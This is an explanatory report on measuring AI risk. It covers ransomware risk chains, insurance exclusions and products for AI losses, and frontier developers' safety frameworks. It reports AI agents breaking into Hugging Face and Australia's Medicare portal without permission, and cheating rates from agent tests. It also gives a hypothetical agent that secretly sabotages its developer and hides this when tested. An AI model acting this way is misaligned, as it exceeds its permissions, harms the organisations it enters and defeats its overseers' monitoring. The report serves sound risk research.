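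They also want to combine test results, incident records and expert judgement, since each leaves something out. Tests show what an AI model can do but not how often criminals will use it. Incident records may omit whether AI was involved. Experts who understand both AI and a particular danger are scarce, so the participants discussed adding skilled general forecasters and simulated experts under human supervision. One problem with simulated experts is that an AI model would be helping to estimate the danger of systems like itself.

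Combining risk models helps less if they all rely on the same misleading test score.

### Using a number that may be wrong

Defenders of the method argue that the chain is useful even if the total is inaccurate, much as Rasmussen's trees were useful for finding weak points in reactors. In the ransomware example, a control that halves the chance of breaking in also halves the total, whether the true figure is $2m or $200m. This assumes that the criminals don't respond by switching to another kind of attack, and current risk models don't account for such adaptation.

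A chain can also show which measurement is most worth making. Suppose the number of attempts per group is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, while the other four estimates are still uncertain by a factor of two. If the errors are unrelated, the total is uncertain by a factor of about 15. Finding the exact chance of breaking in would reduce that factor only to about 13, but narrowing the uncertainty in the number of attempts to a factor of two would reduce it to 4.7. The analyst should therefore study how often criminals attack before running more tests of the AI model.

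Written estimates also make disagreements easier to trace. Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with simulated experts and found that one set of answers differed consistently from the human ones. When they read the reasons given for each estimate, they saw that the question was ambiguous. After they reworded it, the simulated experts' answers became consistent.

The danger is that a company or regulator will use the total to justify releasing an AI model. Suppose a regulator permits release if expected ransomware losses are below $10m a year. The analyst's best guess of $8m would meet that limit, but the average loss over the analyst's range is about $11m, even if the errors are unrelated, because high values pull the average up. A developer could therefore get approval by reporting only the best guess, without changing any of the estimates.

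When a risk estimate omits some scenarios, approval is harder to justify than refusal. If a few well-studied scenarios already exceed the regulator's limit, the total risk must exceed it too, but if they fall below it, the omitted scenarios could still push the total over. Refusal is justified only if the estimates for the studied scenarios are sound. SaferAI's could be too high because they leave out better defences and assume that criminals can get past any safeguards on the AI model.

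SaferAI hopes that better versions of its risk models will help developers decide what to release and help regulators set limits. For now, its results are better suited to choosing defences and planning research.

### Checking the estimates against events

To check a risk model against later events, analysts would have to publish its predictions in advance and say exactly what they would count. They would need many predictions, because a single attack is compatible with almost any estimate of how likely it was. They would also need records of failed attacks and a way to tell which AI models the attackers had used.

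In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe one prediction that outsiders could check. Once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks, one of their models predicts a substantial rise, per criminal group, in ransomware attacks that both lock files and steal data. They expect a rise large enough for security companies to notice. They also planned to publish predictions for experiments before the results were known.

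The rise in AI-assisted attacks in late 2026 is broadly what one would expect from these models, but it is a weak test of them. Japan's count of breach reports, for example, covers neither attempts per group nor losses. AI models and attackers' methods were changing at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from any one advance in AI. In their 2026 report, Jackson and colleagues still describe validation as one of the least developed parts of the field.

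In one partial check, SaferAI changed three of the twelve probabilities in a risk model and sent it to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three changes. This shows that the reviewer was paying attention, but not that the other nine probabilities were right.

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity test, showed the simulated experts the other agents' scores, and asked them to estimate the missing one. With the two leading AI models used in the study, the estimates were off by about 5 percentage points on average. Using the average of the other scores instead gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

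The experts' ranges were much less reliable, containing the true score in 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the test. On one test, the largest errors came when the hidden agent outperformed all the others. A developer assessing its most capable AI model yet would face the same difficulty.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking one part of a risk model at a time. Researchers could randomly give some novice hackers access to an AI model, set everyone the same task, and compare the difference in success between the two groups with the experts' estimate. This would test the estimated chance of breaking in, but it would not show how many criminal groups will try or how much damage they will do. SaferAI's experts disagreed much more about quantities like these than about probabilities.

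## How insurers are treating AI losses

Many insurers already cover AI losses under policies they wrote without AI in mind, so they cannot wait for better risk models. If a shop's chatbot gives a customer bad instructions for wiring a heater and the house burns down, the shop's general liability policy may well pay, because it doesn't exclude such a loss. Coverage lawyers call this unstated cover "silent AI", by analogy with silent cyber cover.

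In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies as of March 2026. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a push to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

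### What the new exclusions remove

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, the Verisk subsidiary that drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes Verisk's summary of them.

| Form | Claims it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
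|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The first form defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text, images and code (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). With that form attached, the shop's policy would probably not cover the fire. Coverage is less clear if an employee had used AI to draft half the instructions and then checked them. Lyons expects disputes over how broadly the exclusions apply.

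More than 60 insurance groups, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, and regulators have approved over 80 per cent of the requests, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers with permission don't have to use the exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November, but nobody will know how widely insurers use them until more policies come up for renewal.

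Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley's wording excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover merely because the person suing it alleged that AI was involved.

Other insurers use a sublimit, a lower cap on one kind of loss within a policy. For example, a $10m cyber policy might pay at most $500,000 for losses involving AI. CSIS reports that some cyber and professional liability policies now cap AI losses at a small fraction of the full limit.

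Cyber insurers including Beazley and QBE are reviewing their policy wording for AI agents, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026). One difficulty is deciding whether an agent that breaks into a system without human instruction counts as an attacker under a policy written for human hackers.

The insurance broker Marsh opposes broad AI exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and noted that there had been very few claims so far (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI will often be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss.

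### Policies that do cover AI

Munich Re has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and its customer agree on a level of accuracy for a particular AI tool, and the policy pays if the tool falls below it. Suppose a software company promises banks that its tool will catch 95 per cent of forged invoices. If the tool catches only 90 per cent, the company owes the banks compensation and Munich Re covers the cost, up to a limit for each guarantee. Munich Re can test a tool before insuring it, and it has insured a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself.

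HSB, a Munich Re subsidiary, launched AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. It covers lawsuits over injury, property damage, libel or copyright infringement caused by a business's use of AI. In one of HSB's examples, a shop employee uses a chatbot to write instructions for installing a dishwasher, and the dishwasher floods a customer's home. HSB sells the coverage through other insurers, which add it to their own policies. The launch announcement doesn't mention technical tests or coverage limits.

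HSB presents the product as filling the gap that the new exclusions leave. But in another of its examples, an AI-controlled air-conditioning system drips on the floor and someone slips. The system may not be generative AI, so a policy with only the standard exclusion might still cover the claim, although Berkley's wording would exclude it.

AIUC offers up to $50m of coverage per customer and requires certification against its own safety standard, with outside tests every quarter. Armilla, another specialist, offers up to $25m. AXA XL added generative AI to one of its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own systems, so the addition doesn't cover a firm whose staff only use ChatGPT.

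These limits would cover most ordinary lawsuits, but not the largest claims against AI developers. OpenAI reportedly has about $300m of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement.

### A map of 55 threats

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products as of May 2026. Fourteen of the products covered AI explicitly, six were older types such as cyber and crime insurance, and six were exclusions. Three people independently judged from public documents how each product treated each threat, then settled their disagreements. They found no public position on 969 of the 1,430 combinations and classed 243 as covered, 127 as unclear and 91 as excluded.

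| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Explicitly covered | False output ("hallucination"), copyright infringement, model drift (accuracy that declines as conditions change) |
| Unclear under older policies | Staff using AI tools without approval, attacks that run up a firm's computing bill |
| Actively excluded | AI-generated designs by architects and engineers |
| Outside ordinary private insurance | Lying to investors about AI, agents whose design leaves them open to data theft, dependence on a few foundation models |

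Leung and colleagues conclude that insurers are specialising by type of AI risk, with Munich Re concentrating on drift, Armilla on hallucination and the cyber insurer Coalition on deepfakes. Their own counts only partly support this, because AIUC's policy covered 44 of the 55 threats and one of Coalition's covered 41.

The counts also rely on advertising, which may not match the contract. If a product page named hallucination, the researchers counted it as covered. They acknowledge that their figure for explicit cover is therefore an upper bound.

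Insurance cover also does not match reported harm. In a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents, deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products cover it. Seven cover model drift, which had no recorded incidents, though drift may be under-reported because a slow loss of accuracy rarely makes the news. A deepfake policy may pay for the response to a fraud but not for the stolen money. Recovering that money would still depend on the wording of the victim's crime insurance.

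Leung and colleagues consider only one threat in the last tier a new problem for insurance, the shared use of foundation models. Thousands of businesses build their products on the same few of these general-purpose models, so a faulty update to one could cause claims at many insurers in the same week. No product in the study covers that combined loss, which would also be harder to model than hurricane damage because a hurricane has a measurable wind speed and a known path. Of the other threats in the tier, deliberate lies have never been insurable, and companies can redesign a vulnerable agent.

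Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply more than 80 per cent of this market, and that most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from another supplier. A backup helps if a model stops working, but not if the model keeps running and gives wrong answers that nobody notices.

### What time and data would cure

Insurers may refuse to cover AI because they have no loss history for it, because they can't tell who would be liable, or because one failure could lead to thousands of claims. These reasons have different remedies, but people often treat them as one.

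Insurers lack a loss history for AI, and more claims would help most. Known losses range from the C$812 that Air Canada owed after its chatbot invented a refund policy to Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement, so an average is not very informative. But Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so claims records will go out of date quickly. They suggest basing prices partly on repeated tests of each customer's system.

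Loss records also won't show an insurer how a particular customer uses AI. Firms with the riskiest systems have the most reason to buy cover, and an insurer that can't identify them may charge careful firms too much and lose their business. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, judged that generative AI clearly failed three of nine standard tests of insurability, and CSIS considers insurers' lack of information about their customers' AI use the most fundamental failure.

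Clarifying who is liable for AI losses requires court rulings and laws more than data. If a bank's AI agent leaks customers' records, the fault could lie with the bank, the company that built the agent or the developer of the underlying model. Developers' standard contracts often limit what they owe a business customer to a year's fees, which leaves the bank with most of the loss. But a contract can't settle claims by outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that, during a test, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company that had no contract with OpenAI. Courts will gradually settle who is liable in such cases, though a single ruling could raise the cost of claims against thousands of policyholders at once.

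Accumulation is the problem that more time and data would help least. Suppose 1,000 firms each buy $1m of cover against an AI failure that has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year. Their failures could be independent, or the firms could all use the same model and fail together if it fails. In both cases, investors want a return of 5 per cent a year on the money the insurer keeps ready for a bad year.

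| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10m | $10m |
| Most years | About 7 to 13 claims | No claims |
| Money kept ready | $20m | $1bn |
| Yearly cost of keeping it ready | $1m | $50m |
| Premium per firm, before expenses | $11,000 | $60,000 |

If failures were independent, claims would exceed $20m in fewer than one year in 500. With the shared model, the insurer needs the full $1bn to survive the one bad year in a hundred. Few firms would pay $60,000 a year to avoid an average loss of $10,000. Better data would not lower that price, because everyone in the example already knows the risk exactly.

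If the firms were divided equally among four models that failed independently, $250m would be enough in all but about one year in 1,700, and the premium would fall to $22,500. An insurer therefore needs to know which model each customer uses, and could collect that data now. The four models might not fail independently, though, because researchers have demonstrated attacks that work on many models. Trout and colleagues know of no such attack that has caused a major loss.

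### Reporting and verification

CSIS and Trout and colleagues both want a US government body to run an anonymous database of AI incidents, modeled on an aviation system that gives pilots limited protection from penalties in return for reporting near misses. Both also want to require companies to report severe incidents, as an Illinois law of July 2026 requires frontier AI developers to do within 72 hours. Such reporting would help build the missing loss history, but it would not capture every failure, because an agent can give plausible wrong answers without anyone noticing.

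Independent verification would give insurers information they lack about their customers. A Connecticut law of June 2026 lets the state license up to five organisations to check AI systems from July 2027. Participation is voluntary, and verification carries some weight as evidence in court. Insurers could also offer verified customers lower premiums.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that states would license the verifiers and ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the verification proposal, funded the CSIS report. The share ban would remove one conflict of interest, but a developer could still choose the most lenient of the five verifiers.

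### A backstop modelled on nuclear law

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because utilities would not build nuclear plants without more accident coverage than private insurers would provide. Each large reactor now carries about $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors must contribute up to about $158m per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16bn. The Act limits the industry's liability to about that amount, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate victims for any damage beyond it.

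According to CSIS, a government-backed insurance scheme for AI might start with about $500m of private cover, followed by an industry-funded pool of tens of billions of dollars. The government would pay only for losses above both layers. This structure is meant to keep developers' own money at risk, whereas the US terrorism insurance programme charges nothing in advance.

The comparison with reactors has limits. The United States has fewer than 100 power reactors, all at known sites, so an accident is easy to identify. A faulty AI model could cause scattered losses in every industry, and the law would have to define which of them counted as one event. Also, only a few frontier developers would share the bill. If five of them funded a $20bn pool equally, each would owe $4bn, perhaps just as the disaster was driving away their customers. Leung and colleagues expect a government backstop to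 come last, after insurers have tried narrower measures such as sublimits on losses from any one model supplier.

The law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims and expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyber. Their view is plausible for ordinary lawsuits, but a record of separate claims would not solve the problem of the shared model. CSIS replies that if the optimists are right, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. But the backstop could still do harm if developers took less care because they expected the government to pay.

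### Would insurers make AI safer?

Supporters of these proposals hope that insurers will make AI developers safer by charging careless ones more. Trout and colleagues cite nuclear power, where they say insurers priced accidents accurately with very little data. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own inspection body, and operators that did well in inspections paid lower premiums. Serious accidents became rarer, but government regulators had also tightened their rules, so it is unclear how much insurance contributed.

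Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example. In a 2025 study discussed by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover more than on improving customers' security, and that reimbursing ransoms may have helped finance more attacks. Insurers did demand better login security after 2020, but only after a run of costly claims, and they have no claims to learn from for a catastrophe that has never happened.

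A cap on what insurers pay also recreates the judgment-proof problem, but for the insurer instead of the firm. An insurer that covers only the first $500m has no financial reason to reward precautions that would cut a disaster's damage from $1tn to $100bn.

Trout and colleagues accept that nobody can insure against human extinction, but think that covering lesser disasters with related causes may help control the risk. That could work for precautions that prevent both small and large break-ins, such as keeping AI agents from escaping their test environments. It would do little about a danger that didn't cause smaller, insured losses first.

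## How AI developers' risk frameworks deal with harms that have no record

The companies that build the most capable AI models can't learn from past disasters of the kind they most want to prevent, because none has happened. Many of them have instead published frameworks based on what a model can do. The developer lists dangerous abilities in advance, tests each new model for them and chooses safeguards according to the results. For example, a model that can break into well-protected computer systems gets stronger safeguards even if nobody has yet lost money because of it.

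### One framework, step by step

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company first identifies severe risks, drawing on its own research and on advice from outside experts and governments. The current list has four categories: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections; and loss of control.

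OpenAI then describes levels of ability within a category. For cyber attacks there are three.

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Give help that is already publicly available, or assist attacks that use known methods |
| 2 | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful software flaws |
| 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |

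Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a new tier. A low score can help rule out the tier, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it, so staff also consider other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. They treat a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users with better tools may get more out of it later. OpenAI then judges how much risk remains after safeguards. If too much remains, it doesn't release the model until it has added more safeguards. After release, it watches for incidents, looks for their causes and reports incidents when the law requires it.

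OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. The Basel formula treats missing evidence in the opposite way, rewarding a bank for having no recorded losses.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an older policy that remains the basis of its approach, has two thresholds. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a model called Astra, and paused work on it. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

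OpenAI therefore took a burdensome precaution without waiting for anyone to be harmed. It was less well prepared for a model at the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to such a model.

### When the estimate is too low

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a weakness in basing safeguards on a model's estimated ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

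OpenAI had listed loss of control as a severe risk in May, before it disclosed the breach in July, so a longer list of risks would not have helped. The problem was measurement. When a developer underestimates a model, the same mistake hides some of the danger and leaves the model with too few safeguards, much like a common-cause failure in a reactor.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin reports that the monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed. The rule still depends on an estimate of a model's ability, but the threshold is low enough that a moderate underestimate matters less. OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework,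 most of which dated from 2023.

### What gets onto the list

Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a dangerous ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder. A danger that nobody knows how to measure is therefore not tracked, however severe it might be. OpenAI puts some of these dangers in separate "research categories" while it works on ways to test for them. One is autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself without permission.

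The research categories serve a similar purpose to insurers' lists of emerging risks, and both can include only dangers that someone has already thought of. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that the policy covers only specific, named and measurable threats.

OpenAI is typical in this respect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject, 50 per cent if it covered the subject in moderate detail but with important gaps, and 100 per cent if its treatment was exemplary. Promises that a company "will" do something scored higher than statements that it "may". The researchers then averaged the scores, weighting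 each criterion by its importance.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. On commitments to look for previously unknown risks, nine of the twelve companies scored 0 per cent and none scored above 10 per cent. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA mentioned that testing might reveal new risks, but no company committed to a process for finding them.

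The scores measure what companies promise in one document, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic published research in 2022 on open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for harmful behaviour without a fixed list, but work outside the framework did not count towards the score. Meta and Cohere scored 50 per cent on a separate criterion, which covered the search for new risks after release. The benchmark is deliberately demanding and comes largely from SaferAI, which ran the evaluation and also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

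Still, the standard behind this finding seems possible to meet. Stelling and colleagues note that in its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI included a team effort to find and add new categories of risk, and acknowledged that its existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

Some companies have revised their frameworks since the evaluation. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must explain how Anthropic chose which catastrophic risks to assess. Outsiders can use that explanation to challenge the list, but explaining the list is easier than searching for risks it omits. In its May framework, OpenAI refers to "structured processes" for identifying risks but gives little detail on how they would find a fifth category.

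### What California and the EU require

California and the EU have brought these voluntary frameworks into law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework and explain the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also requires a framework.

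| Source | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | A foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of property damage, in a single incident |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | A risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that can spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society |
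| Anthropic's policy | Catastrophic risk | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems |

SB 53 is also limited to incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, commits a cyber attack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. A developer can comply without looking for other ways its model could cause a disaster.

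The EU code is broader. Signatories must assess four named risks, the same four that OpenAI lists. They must also list other risks that could be systemic, using evidence such as past incidents and near misses, and decide which ones their model poses. This comes close to the commitment missing from the twelve frameworks. But the code leaves the methods largely open. Jackson and colleagues point out that it calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and experts don't agree on what the state of the art is.

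The same harm can meet one definition but not the other. If criminals used an AI model in 10,000 separate ransomware attacks that cost $200,000 each, the total would be $2bn, but no single attack would come near California's threshold. The EU definition has no single-incident threshold, so a developer might have to count the attacks together.

California can fine a developer up to $1m for each violation of the developer's own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation, according to Stelling and colleagues. The fines give developers a reason to promise less, since a company that says it "may" invite outside testers can hardly violate that commitment. Some developers had already started to promise less. In August 2025, the month before California enacted the law, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many of its commitments.

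### How much risk, and compared with what?

Ziosi and colleagues identify several conflicts between these practices and established risk management. Safety engineers normally limit risk itself, which combines probability and harm. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a chance of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An ability threshold includes neither probability nor harm, so a model open only to 100 vetted researchers would be in the same tier as an identical model open to millions, although the second is much more likely to help a criminal. OpenAI considers such differences when it judges the remaining risk, but all twelve companies scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept.

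Many developers also assess how much risk a model adds to what already exists, such as a competitor's model. This is reasonable, since withholding a model does little good if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But the baseline can rise with each new model, so small increases compound. If each model adds 10 per cent to the risk of the one before, the risk after ten models is about 2.6 times what it was.

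According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind added a provision in 2025 that lets it justify a release by comparison with competitors. Anthropic's policy has also allowed such comparisons since 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. When a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and promises to disclose the risk in absolute terms as well. This disclosure makes a rise in the baseline level of risk easier to see but doesn't prevent it.

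The safeguards also lack a track record. The regional bank knows from experience that phoning a supplier exposes a forged invoice. AI developers have used many of their safeguards for only a few years, and Ziosi and colleagues find very limited evidence of how well those safeguards work. A risk register could therefore show a low risk score after controls even though nobody knows whether the controls will work.

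### Is a usable record forming?

Several public databases now record cases of AI going wrong, including the AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD, which both collect incidents from around the world. Ziosi and colleagues note that such databases rely heavily on voluntary reports, so they tend to contain the events that attracted attention, which may be neither the most common nor the most severe. The databases also don't show how often people used AI without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the counts.

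Developers know more about their own systems than outsiders do. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. These cases can be more informative than news stories because OpenAI can examine what an agent did and why. But OpenAI decides what to investigate and publish, so a rise in the number of published cases could mean worse behaviour, better monitoring or greater openness.

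Incidents can also go unreported for months. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that nobody told the government until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor, so the breach would count for little in a record based on the cost of the damage. It would count for more in a record of near misses, because an agent had entered a government system without permission.

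When a type of failure has no record, tests can provide a failure rate. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios of its own. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Since every model faces the same scenarios, the comparison is fairer than one based on published incidents. However, Gray Swan chose the scenarios, and the rates could be very different in ordinary work.

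It is less clear whether any of these records can warn of a catastrophe. Suppose an agent cheats openly in 5 per cent of runs and secretly sabotages its developer's work in one run in 100,000. The developer trains it to stop cheating, and open cheating falls tenfold, to 0.5 per cent of runs. The sabotage may still be just as common, or the agent may have learned to hide more of what it does. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need about 300,000 runs with no sabotage to show that it occurs in fewer than one run in 100,000. Even that would prove little if the agent could tell it was being tested.

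AI incidents might still help identify companies with weak controls, as frequent small losses did for banks. Scoring them as near misses, as nuclear engineers do, is harder because it requires knowing which safeguards remained. For the Medicare breach, an analyst would need to know what else the agent could have reached and what would have stopped it. Publishing those details for each incident would be more useful than listing more incidents.

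### Three views of the fit

Stelling and colleagues think established risk management can be adapted to AI developers. Their best argument is that much of it needs no loss data. A company can appoint a senior risk officer, set up a board committee and have internal auditors check its work before anything has gone wrong. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0 per cent on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described an executive risk officer in any detail. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 75 per cent for governance, compared with a median of 20 per cent.

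The same exercise gives only 39 per cent for analysing risks and deciding which are acceptable. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for this may not exist yet. The evidence for their view is therefore strongest on who should make decisions and weakest on how to tell whether a model is safe enough.

A second view is that existing risk management suits firms that use AI but not those that develop it. The OCC's framework for bank examiners supports the first part of this view, since it keeps AI within existing risk categories. A bank that lets an AI agent pay invoices can cap the agent's payments at €100,000 a day, which limits the direct loss even if nobody knows why the agent might fail.

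Jackson and colleagues support the other half, though they don't discuss firms that only use AI. They think developers need new methods, and are trying to build some, because nobody can list in advance every way a general-purpose AI system might fail.

The division is useful, but Ziosi and colleagues find the roles increasingly blurred because some companies both develop models and sell services based on them, and customers can retrain a model for their own purposes. The bank's cap also does not limit accumulation across all the firms that use the same model.

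The harshest criticism is that a framework misleads people by presenting an unmeasured danger in a familiar form. Power made this argument about ERM in general, and Mowshowitz's objection to OpenAI's policy is similar. Ziosi and colleagues report that Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, who recommend taxonomies of AI risks to reduce blind spots, also warn that taxonomies can give a false sense of completeness. At the time of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had a category for loss of control, a set of tiers and an incident response plan, but it was not monitoring the model.

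Astra is the best evidence that AI developers' risk frameworks do more than reassure people. OpenAI paused work on this valuable model because of a threshold it had written down in advance, and then accepted a large increase in computing costs. But the pause depended on tests that could detect Astra's abilities. OpenAI also lists harmful manipulation as a severe risk, yet no test result could trigger a pause for manipulation, because OpenAI has not defined any tiers for it and expects to deal with it mostly by monitoring models after release.
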